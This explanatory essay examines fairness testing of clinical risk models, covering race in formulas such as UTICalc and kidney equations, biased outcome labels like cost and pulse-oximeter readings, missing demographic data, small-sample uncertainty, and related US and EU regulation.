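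The 2018 version of UTICalc, a calculator that estimates a young child's risk of urinary tract infection, used five yes-or-no factors: whether the child was under 12 months, was a circumcised boy, was Black, had a fever above 39°C, and had another source of fever. It recommended collecting urine by catheter when the risk was 2% or more. In 2020 its developers found that dropping race narrowed the gap in sensitivity but barely changed the number of infections diagnosed. They kept race and added an alert for children whose result depended on it. The 2022 version dropped race and added two factors, a previous urinary infection and a fever lasting 48 hours or more.

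In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) compared the calculator's 2018 and 2022 versions. Shaikh helped develop the calculator. After excluding children with missing data, they had a test set of 292 children, 112 of whom were Black.

They first measured equal opportunity as the gap in sensitivity between Black children and other children. They then built a decision tree to follow each child through the visit. The doctor decides whether to use a catheter. If so, a urine test comes back positive or negative, and the doctor decides whether to give antibiotics. The child either has an infection or does not, and one infection in ten resists the drug.

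Each path ends in a utility, a number for how good the outcome is. The child's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its path. Expected-utility parity is the difference between the groups' average expected utilities, here the average for other children minus the average for Black children.

| | With race (2018) | Without race (2022) | *p*-value of change |
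|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in sensitivity | 0.438 | 0.141 | below 0.0001 |
| Share recommended a catheter | 58.6% | 56.2% | 0.65 |
| Expected utility | 0.9504 | 0.9499 | 0.54 |
| Gap in expected utility | −0.0151 | −0.0068 | 0.44 |

The sensitivity gap fell by about 30 percentage points, while expected utility and its gap did not change significantly. The utility gap was negative with both versions, meaning that Black children had slightly higher expected utility.

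The overall catheter rate stayed steady, but the new version changed the recommendation for 77 of the 292 children, about one in four. Among Black children, 27 gained a catheter recommendation, 7 lost one and 78 stayed the same. Among the others, 8 gained one, 35 lost one and 137 stayed the same. The net increase of 20 among Black children offset most of the net decrease of 27 among the rest.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that making predictions fairer does not necessarily make outcomes fairer. That is true in principle, but there are several reasons to think the new version may have made a difference to the children.

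The utilities are based on bills. A visit costs $900 without a catheter and $1,300 with one, plus $23.67 for the catheter. Antibiotics cost $4, and an infection that persists leads to another $900 visit. Care for a healthy child costs $900 without a catheter and about $1,324 with one. Care for an infected child costs about $1,328 if the doctor tests and cures the infection at once, and $1,804 if the doctor sends the child home untreated.

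In dollars, a missed infection costs $476 and a needless catheter $424, so the two errors are almost equally bad. These figures leave out pain and lasting kidney damage. A 2% threshold, however, implies that a missed infection is 49 times as bad as a needless catheter. To reconcile the costs with the threshold, Anderson and colleagues put the costs through a quadratic formula and chose its constant so that the decision tree would switch at exactly 2%.

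The probabilities in the tree also come from the calculator. If the calculator wrongly gives an infected child a low risk, the tree counts that child as probably healthy and assigns a high expected utility. Anderson and colleagues recalibrated the predictions and again found almost no change in expected utility. A measure that counts the infections actually missed, such as subgroup net benefit, would still be a better check.

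Averaging over all children also makes a difference harder to see. About 70 of every 1,000 feverish children are infected, so raising sensitivity by 30 percentage points would find 21 more infections. That matters a great deal to those 21 children but barely changes an average over all 1,000.

The sample was also small. To estimate uncertainty, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 100 children each. About 38 children in each sample would be Black, and if 7% of them were infected, the sensitivity for Black children would be based on two or three cases. The *p*-values are also hard to reconcile with the reported spread. The change in the utility gap is about three times its standard deviation (0.0083 against 0.0027) and the change in the sensitivity gap only about twice (0.297 against 0.149), yet the researchers call only the change in sensitivity significant.

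Finally, the developers dropped race from the new version and added two other inputs. The added inputs may explain part of the improvement in sensitivity, and the study cannot separate their effect from that of dropping race.

### Race in other clinical formulas

UTICalc is one of many formulas that have used race. The direction of the adjustment varies, and so does the likely harm.

| Formula | Adjustment for Black patients | Likely effect |
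|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Higher estimated function | Later referral and transplant |
| Lung function | Lower expected volume | Lost function looks normal |
| Heart disease risk | Higher estimated risk | More prescriptions for statins |
| UTICalc, 2018 version | Lower estimated risk | Fewer catheters, more missed infections |

Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation, once standard in the United States, multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. This raised an estimate of 18 to 20.9, above the threshold of 20 at which American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

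Lung function tests compare the air a patient can blow out with the volume expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Many programs lowered the expected volume for Black patients by 10% to 15%. A 15% reduction lowers an expected volume of 4 litres to 3.4 litres. A patient who blows 2.6 litres then reaches 76% of the expected volume instead of 65%, and so may seem to have much milder disease.

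The older American heart risk calculator estimates a higher ten-year risk for Black patients than for others with the same risk factors. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, from the US health policy research organisation KFF, warns that this may lead doctors to prescribe statins disproportionately to Black patients. AAFP's *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools* cites an example from the family doctor Bonzo Reddick, in which the calculator estimates a higher risk for a 40-year-old Black man who does not smoke than for a White man of the same age who does.

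### The case for removing race

Those who would remove race from clinical formulas argue that it is a social classification. KFF notes that race correlates poorly with genetic ancestry, even though some diseases are more common among people of certain ancestry. On this view, a formula that treats race as biology is mistaken and may lead doctors to make the same mistake.

When race predicts illness, it usually stands in for something else, such as poverty, exposure to pollution or poor access to care. It is a crude substitute because two Black patients can differ in all of these, and a patient of mixed race has no clear answer when asked their race. AAFP mentions one such patient who was confused by having to choose.

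Using recorded diagnoses as a stand-in for disease can also carry past unfairness into future care. If doctors have tested one racial group less often, that group will have fewer recorded diagnoses. A formula that includes race will then estimate a lower risk for people in that group, and the lower estimate becomes a reason to test them less.

The last premise is that something better than race is available. The Digital Medicine Society, which campaigns to retire race-based algorithms, argues that individual care should rely on the most relevant evidence-based factors instead of broad racial categories. UTICalc's developers did this when they replaced race with the child's history and the duration of the fever.

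The premise that better factors can replace race is the most open to challenge, because those factors may be unknown or unrecorded. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) found that a model without race underestimated diabetes risk in racial minorities, even after the researchers added further factors, including family history.

### The case for keeping race

The argument for keeping race in a risk formula is that a risk estimate should help a doctor and patient choose the best care for that patient, and better information leads to choices that are on average at least as good. If race still predicts disease after the formula accounts for its other inputs, dropping race discards useful information. Some patients will then receive worse care because the decision that looks best for them changes.

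The economist Charles Manski defends the use of race in clinical risk formulas in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021). Critics say that a formula should use race only if a plausible causal mechanism explains the difference in risk between groups. Manski replies that a prediction does not need one. Critics also say that many patients find the use of race offensive. He answers that he knows of no research on how many do, and that offence should not stop efforts to make risk estimates more accurate.

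In diabetes, for example, a model based on age and body mass index alone predicts the same risk for an Asian and a White patient of the same age and build, although the Asian patient's risk is higher. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows that models that omit race can produce wrong screening decisions for this reason, and that including race avoids these systematic errors. In the UK Biobank study, including ethnicity more than doubled the Asian group's gain.

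Including race in a model can also make up for poorer data on one group. Suppose that 20% of people in each group have a parent who had a certain cancer, which raises their own risk from 2% to 10%. The records list every affected parent in group A but only half in group B, perhaps because group B's parents had less access to diagnosis. One in nine people in group B with no recorded family history then has an affected parent, so the average risk among people with no recorded history is 2.9% in group B, compared with 2% in group A.

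If the screening threshold is 2.5% and the groups are equal in size, a model that ignores group gives all these people a risk of just under 2.5%, so none of them qualifies for screening. With a model that includes group, those in group B qualify. Eight in nine of them have no affected parent, however, so asking patients about their parents again would be better still.

Manski's argument depends on the formula's risks being correct, with or without race. In practice, formulas come from limited data, and an extra input can make their estimates worse. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* compared a model that ignored race with others that used it, at a threshold of 5%. Among patients whom the model without race classed as low risk, the chance of recurrence was 4.4% for Black patients and 1.2% for White patients. Despite this gap, that model had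 the higher net benefit for both groups, and adding race helped only Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients.

No general rule for or against using race in formulas fits both the diabetes and the colorectal results. A hospital can compare a formula with and without race by calculating the net benefit of each version within each patient group, at the threshold its doctors use. The comparison depends on accurate outcome records. Where doctors have underdiagnosed a group, the version with race may score better simply because it predicts the underdiagnosis.

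### What removal has meant for patients

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more and more specialties and health institutions are dropping tools that rely on race. There is less evidence on how this has affected patients' health than on how it changes their scores. The UTICalc, diabetes and colorectal studies all recalculated risks for people in existing data, and none compared the health of patients treated under the two versions of a tool.

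The most direct effect has been in kidney care. In 2023 the US transplant network required hospitals to restore waiting time that Black candidates had lost because of the old race-based equation, which moved those patients up the list. But *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the race-free equation of 2021 unevenly. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch to race-free estimates in decisions about medication, where kidney function often determines the dose.

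Removing race can also change how regulators judge clinics. Medicare, the US insurance programme for older and disabled people, rates dialysis centres by comparing their patients' deaths with the number expected for patients like theirs. In July 2025 it stopped collecting some of the race and ethnicity data behind that expected number. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes an analysis in which dropping race and ethnicity could make thousands of centres appear better or worse with no change in their care, which could mislead patients who choose a centre by its rating.

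### What US law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024), a regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 92.210), applies this to the tools that doctors use to make decisions. Under the regulation, a hospital must not discriminate through such tools. It must also make reasonable, continuing efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure any of the six characteristics, and reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it finds.

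According to the law firm Baker Donelson, the definition of a tool covers automated and non-automated tools that support clinical decisions, including AI. A paper chart therefore counts. The prohibition took effect on 1 May 2025 (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, 2025).

The rule does not ban race from formulas, and it does not specify a fairness metric or an acceptable gap. The duty to search covers only tools that use a listed input, and income is not listed. Both versions of UTICalc are covered, because the 2022 version still uses age and sex. A model with none of the listed inputs is not covered, however large its performance gap, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to it.

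In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck out provisions of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The regulation, 92.210, was not among them, and the rest of the rule remains in force (Federal Register, 2026).

In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which may affect enforcement. Title VI prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means a harmful effect on one group, whether or not anyone intended it. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent to discriminate.

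LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. Hospitals therefore still had to identify and review their tools in late 2026. It is less certain how HHS would treat a hospital whose tool served Black patients worse without anyone intending it, since Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI. The July rule also removed a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A hospital that wants to use race to improve care for such a group has therefore lost one of its clearest legal grounds for doing so.

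## Errors in the outcome labels and measurements used for testing

Most fairness tests compare a system's output with a reference label, the recorded diagnosis or outcome that the tester treats as the truth. Comparing sensitivity, positive predictive value, calibration, AUROC or net benefit between groups relies on this label being equally accurate in every group. If it is less accurate in one group, a system can pass all of these tests and still serve that group badly, because the label contains the same error as the system's output.

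### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools at an academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile and referred others above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

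The algorithm used one year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital then treated the score as a measure of health need.

The algorithm looked fair when judged against costs, because a given score meant roughly the same cost in both groups (calibration within groups). At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Comparing the groups' selection rates would not have exposed the problem either, although Matos and colleagues suggest that it might have. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those whom the hospital selected automatically, so the algorithm would have seemed to favour them.

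Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they also had the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which let them compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

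Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insured patients can still lack transport, time off work or child care. The researchers also point to discrimination and lower trust in the health system.

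To measure the size of the bias, the researchers simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is probably more than a real algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which an algorithm can only predict.

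### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
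| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the selected patients accounted for about a quarter less of the total cost. This might matter to a hospital that mainly wants to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable label. However, they note that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, which avoidable cost reflects better than total cost.

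Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3% by choosing at random and 26.9% by choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to test a label that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

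Few remedies for bias have produced such a large improvement with such a small change to the model. But these results come from recalculating scores, and the study did not test whether patients became healthier under the new label. A count of chronic conditions also misses any that were never diagnosed, and poorer patients often have incomplete records.

New York State regulators opened an investigation after the study and asked UnitedHealth Group to stop using its algorithm. In 2024 Obermeyer urged the US Senate's finance committee to require more transparency from developers and independent evaluations of their algorithms. In KFF's June 2026 podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, he discussed how much the industry had progressed since 2019. Runquist writes in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026) that health systems are still adopting AI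 faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity.

### When doctors miss a disease more often in one group

Recorded diagnoses, like costs, can be flawed labels, because a diagnosis is recorded only if a doctor looked for the disease and recognised it. Obermeyer, who trained in emergency medicine, told the podcast The Other 80 that emergency departments still miss heart attacks, although doctors learn from the first day that they must not. If nobody discovers the error later, the patient's record shows no heart attack.

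Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease. Doctors diagnose 90 of the 100 in group A but only 60 in group B. A system trained on these records flags 80% of the cases that doctors diagnosed and 20% of those they missed. It also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed | 90 | 60 |
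| Diagnosed and flagged | 72 | 48 |
| Undiagnosed but flagged | 2 | 8 |
| Measured sensitivity | 72/90 = 80% | 48/60 = 80% |
| True sensitivity | 74/100 = 74% | 56/100 = 56% |

Measured against the records, the system meets equal opportunity, yet it misses 44 ill patients in group B and 26 in group A. The measured false positive rates are also almost the same, at 10.1% and 10.4%. A calibration check doesn't reveal the problem either, because an average predicted risk of 6% for group B matches the records, although 10% of the group is ill.

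A better system could look worse in testing. If a new version flagged all 40 undiagnosed patients in group B, true sensitivity there would rise from 56% to 88%. But the tester would count all 40 as false alarms, so measured sensitivity would stay at 80% and the measured false positive rate would rise to 13.8%.

### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

A system can also fail one group because an instrument gives it wrong inputs. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries, and its accuracy can vary with skin pigmentation. The first reports of problems in people with darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In a 2020 *New England Journal of Medicine* study that compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples, oximeters missed low oxygen nearly three times as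 often in Black patients as in White patients.

Suppose a warning system flags patients whose oxygen saturation is below 92%, and an oximeter reads three points too high for some patients with darker skin. If one of these patients has a true saturation of 90%, the oximeter shows 93% and the system does not flag them. A fairness test can detect this if the label comes from another source, such as deaths or transfers to intensive care, because sensitivity will be lower in the affected group. If the label is a low reading from the same oximeter, the test will not detect the error.

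Errors in measuring blood oxygen can carry over into the diagnosis of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. Sleep studies often count a breathing event only if oxygen also drops by a set amount. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes research at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, in which oxygen-based scoring identified roughly 20% fewer airflow-defined events in Black participants than in White ones. Doctors commonly class 15 or more events an hour as moderate apnoea. If scoring misses a fifth of a patient's 18 events an hour, the count falls to about 14, which is classed as mild. A model trained and tested on such diagnoses would appear accurate while underestimating the disease in Black patients.

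By late 2026 the FDA had recommended better testing of oximeters but had not required it. In 2013 it had issued non-mandatory guidance asking manufacturers to test on diverse skin tones. Researchers at Johns Hopkins later searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. The trade magazine Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of these terms, up from 4.1% before the guidance. Some manufacturers may have run the tests without mentioning them, but a hospital choosing an oximeter could not have learned this from the summaries.

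In January 2025 the FDA published new draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which was still a draft in April 2026 and would not bind manufacturers even in its final form. The FDA proposed that manufacturers test more people and assess skin tone in two ways, by eye against a colour chart called the Monk Skin Tone Scale and by calculating an angle from measurements of skin colour. A device that performs comparably across skin tones could carry a prominent statement on its label. The FDA also proposed an online list of oximeters that had passed this review, according to the science magazine Undark (2025). The draft excludes oximeters sold for general wellness, sport or aviation, which the FDA does not review before sale, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*.

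Manufacturers have started to advertise accuracy across skin tones. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, gives the company's figure of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. This is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, and it could hide a gap between skin-tone groups if Philips calculated it for all participants together. For example, an error of 1.4 points in 85% of participants and 2.5 points in the 15% with the darkest skin would also give 1.6 overall. Squaring also removes the sign, so the figure does not distinguish readings that are too high, which conceal low oxygen, from readings that are too low.

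### Images that software has reconstructed

Software can also alter a measurement before a diagnostic system receives it. Hospitals use AI to turn noisy scans into clearer images, which allows a lower X-ray dose or a faster MRI scan. The FDA has cleared more than 80 such devices. Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, tested whether this step changes later diagnoses. They added simulated noise to chest X-rays from a public collection of 65,240 patients and to brain MRI scans from 501 tumour examinations. Three types of AI model then reconstructed the images, and diagnostic models trained on the original images analysed the reconstructions.

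As noise increased, a standard measure of image quality fell by 26% for MRI and 9% for X-rays, but the average AUROC on X-rays changed by only about 1%.

The researchers measured fairness by the largest gap between groups in either sensitivity or false positive rate. On the original images, the average gap was 5 percentage points by sex, 17 by age and 7 by race. After reconstruction, the gap by sex grew by a median of 24%, or roughly one point, though in some cases the change was about five points. On X-rays, the researchers compared 12 findings under three reconstruction methods, for a total of 36 comparisons. The sex gap changed significantly in eight of these, growing each time. Chance alone would produce about two significant results. The age gap changed significantly in 12 and shrank in eight of those.

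No change in the race gap was statistically significant, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a real change. Some changes became significant when the researchers excluded very small groups. The noise was simulated, and researchers dispute how accurate the labels in large chest X-ray collections are. Wohlrapp and colleagues also retrained the reconstruction models for fairness, which reduced the median increase in the sex gap from 24% to between 8% and 11%. They advise developers to work on the diagnostic model first, because most of the gap existed before reconstruction.

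### How to test a label

The easiest check is to compare groups on a second outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions and laboratory results. A hospital can often do this with records it already has. If patients with the same score are sicker in one group by the second measure, either the label or the model is flawed. But the second outcome can have the same flaw as the first. Blood test results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests, and even deaths, which are hard to overlook, depend partly on the treatment patients received.

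Expert relabelling is more expensive. Several clinicians review the same images or records without knowing the patient's group or the original diagnosis, and their combined judgement becomes the label. Three readers spending two minutes on each of 2,000 images would need 200 hours in total. Relabelling corrects misread images and careless coding, but the experts can judge only the evidence they are given. They cannot find a disease in a patient whom nobody examined, and an oximeter reading that is too high will mislead them.

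The most direct way to find missed patients is to give a definitive test to a random sample of those the system did not flag. In the underdiagnosis example, 3.1% of unflagged patients in group A are ill, compared with 5.2% in group B. Testing 200 from each group would find about six ill patients in group A and ten in group B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hospital would need to test about 1,500 unflagged patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That may be feasible for a blood test but hardly for a biopsy, and patients who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. A hospital can make the sample more efficient by testing a larger share of patients with scores just below the threshold, where missed cases are likely to be more common, and weighting the results to represent all unflagged patients. It still has to test some patients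 with very low scores, because a system trained on faulty labels may give its lowest scores to the patients doctors overlooked.

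## Missing data on groups and the limits of small samples

Even with accurate labels, a fairness test needs a record of each patient's group and enough ill patients in each group to tell a real gap from chance. Health records often lack the group information, and smaller groups rarely have enough ill patients.

### Which groups researchers compare

Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, looked at how 73 healthcare AI studies from 2020 to 2024 defined their groups. Some studies used several characteristics.

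| Type of characteristic | Studies | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 66 (90%) | Sex (49), race or ethnicity (47), age (26) |
| Socioeconomic | 14 (19%) | Insurance (6), income (5), education (5) |
| Clinical | 10 (14%) | Disease status (3) |
| Institutional | 4 (5%) | Hospital location (2) |

Language was not among the characteristics found. Only about a third of the studies compared age groups, although almost every health record contains a date of birth.

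The search was for the phrase "bias mitigation", so these researchers had already set out to study fairness. Other developers often have less data on patient groups. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 17 prominent papers on cardiovascular risk in the general population, and eight of them had no data on race or ethnicity. In *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that research concentrates on a few characteristics and rarely involves clinicians.

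Mahamadou and colleagues then asked 28 patients, clinicians and developers at Stanford Health Care which people three AI tools might be more likely to harm. One tool predicts which repeat laboratory tests will show no change, one looks for a rare heart muscle disease in electrocardiograms, and one predicts readmission. The answers suggested 11 groups, most of them defined by social circumstances or illness. Interviews like these can help researchers choose which groups to test, but they need patient data to find out whether a tool works worse for those groups.

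Even race has no standard definition. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a study that found 14 racial classifications in 60 papers on algorithmic fairness, none of which matched the US census. They also cite research in which small changes to the definitions could double the measured disparity.

### What the records leave out

Hospitals that buy AI devices often cannot see how the manufacturer tested them. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, cite a review of FDA-approved AI devices that found information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4% of them, on age groups for fewer than 19% and on socioeconomic factors for fewer than 1%.

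Ahmed (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, describes gaps in several of the large registries that researchers use to train these models. The American registry ACS-NSQIP has more than 12.5 million cases, but its race data are often incomplete, and smaller and community hospitals are underrepresented. The National Inpatient Sample, which represents over 33 million US hospital discharges a year, dropped race from its 2023 release. The joint replacement registry for England, Wales and Northern Ireland does not record ethnicity, so researchers have to link it to hospital records to get that information.

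Missing data can hide a gap when the patients without a recorded group differ from those with one. Suppose group B has 100 ill patients, and the hospital has recorded ethnicity for 60 of them, mostly people who visit often. The system flags 48 of these 60 (80%), but only 20 of the other 40 (50%), because it has less of their medical history. Sensitivity in group B is therefore 68%. A tester who excludes patients with no recorded ethnicity will measure 80%. If group A's sensitivity is also 80%, the test will show no gap.

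The simplest safeguard is to report patients with no recorded group as a separate row. Here that row would show a sensitivity of 50%, so the hospital would know that something was wrong, though not which group was affected. Adding these patients to the majority group would hide the problem. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* mentions a study of more than 9 million patient records in which over 85% of people either described themselves as White or did not report their ethnic origin. Combining those two categories makes it impossible to tell how well a model works for either.

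Wrong entries also make gaps look smaller. Suppose sensitivity is 90% in group A and 60% in group B, but one in five patients recorded as group B belongs to group A. The measured sensitivity in group B is then 66%, and the measured gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. According to Ahmed, misclassification in US health databases is most common among Asian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Hispanic patients. Researchers sometimes estimate missing ethnicity from census data on where people live, which introduces the same kind of error.

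### Why "Other" does not work as a group

When a group is too small to analyse, researchers often merge it with others. Ahmed describes a study by Lucas and co-authors that used ACS-NSQIP data on 112,077 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer. The researchers trained four models to predict readmission within 30 days and compared them using the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment law. A model passes if one group's rate of favourable predictions is between 0.8 and 1.25 times the other's.

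The models passed when Black patients were compared with White patients. They failed only for the category "Other", which made up less than 6% of the patients, or at most about 6,700 people. Lucas and co-authors noted that this category may have included people whose race had been misclassified or who had not identified it themselves.

When a fairness test groups patients as "Other", it is hard to tell who was treated unfairly, if anyone was. Suppose "Other" contains 100 ill Pacific Islander patients, of whom the system flags 60, and 100 ill patients who declined to state their race, of whom it flags 90. Sensitivity for "Other" is then 75%, but it is 60% for the first group and 90% for the second. Another hospital's "Other" category will contain a different mix of patients, so its results may differ even if the system works equally well for each group at both hospitals. If the test finds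 a gap, the hospital does not know whose data to collect or which patients to warn.

Passing the four-fifths rule is also weak evidence of fairness because the rule, like demographic parity, ignores whether predictions are correct. All four models in the readmission study had significantly different AUROCs, false positive rates and false negative rates between racial groups.

A hospital that cannot report small groups separately can at least publish how many patients from each are in "Other". It should also keep the original entries, so that it can analyse the groups separately once it has more patients.

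### Rules on recording and disclosing groups

The STANDING Together recommendations, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2024, aim to improve health datasets. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. The 29 recommendations are divided into two sets. Under the first, people who compile a dataset should describe who is in it, who is missing and what its limitations are. Under the second, people who use the data should identify groups at risk of worse results and test how the AI system performs for them. The recommendations are voluntary and are not intended as a checklist.

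A US federal rule required some of this information. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that, from January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool, often called a model card. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme, and hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

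According to *Decision support interventions* (2024), ONC's guide to the requirement, developers had to state whether the tool used any of nine types of patient information, including race, ethnicity, language, sex and date of birth. They also had to describe how representative their training data were and report the tool's validity and fairness on test data.

The model card let developers mark fairness results from outside data, or from the hospital's own patients, as unavailable, so the only fairness result they had to provide came from the same source as the training data. The rule did not say which fairness measure to use. At a minimum, developers had to describe how representative their data was on the characteristics the tool used as inputs. A developer whose tool ignored race could have argued that it need not describe the racial make-up of its data, although such a tool can still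 perform worse for one racial group.

ONC's HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes the requirement from 28 December 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends the requirement that developers manage the risks of these tools. That requirement had covered fairness. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The estimated $1.55 billion saving is for the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others, so it does not show what the cards cost.

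Most public comments opposed the change. Some said the cards were mainly useful to the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, which seems right, since a nurse responding to an alert has no time to read about training data. Many predictive tools fall outside the FDA's review of devices. The cards also showed hospitals which tools used inputs such as race or age, information they need to comply with the nondiscrimination rule. Hospitals can still ask for it in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small clinic will probably find it harder than a large hospital group to get a vendor to agree.

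EU law can restrict testers' use of the data they need. EU data protection law prohibits processing special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not special categories, so for fairness testing the restriction matters most when comparing ethnic groups. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act of 2024 made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who strictly needed such data to detect and correct bias.

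In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems, as well as those that build them, and relaxing the requirement that the processing be strictly necessary. The EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping that requirement in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final agreement restored it, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the new legal basis as extended. The exception is now in a new Article 4a, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

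The digital rights group EDRi says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. The exception allows testers to use such data but does not require anyone to collect them, so it does little to help a hospital that has never recorded ethnicity. The amendment also postponed the Act's high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, until August 2028.

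### How many patients a comparison needs

Suppose a system flags 40 of 50 ill patients in a group, a sensitivity of 80%. Another 50 patients from the same group would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well. For a sensitivity *p* measured on *n* ill patients, it extends in each direction by about

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

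If a model detects 80% of cases in a group with 50 ill patients, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or about 11 percentage points, so the confidence interval runs from 69% to 91%. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many ill patients.

The number of healthy patients does not affect this interval. If the sepsis model that Wong and colleagues tested flagged about 60% of Black patients with sepsis, the interval would be 13 percentage points either way at Oregon, which had 53 such patients, and 3 points at Emory, which had 1,074.

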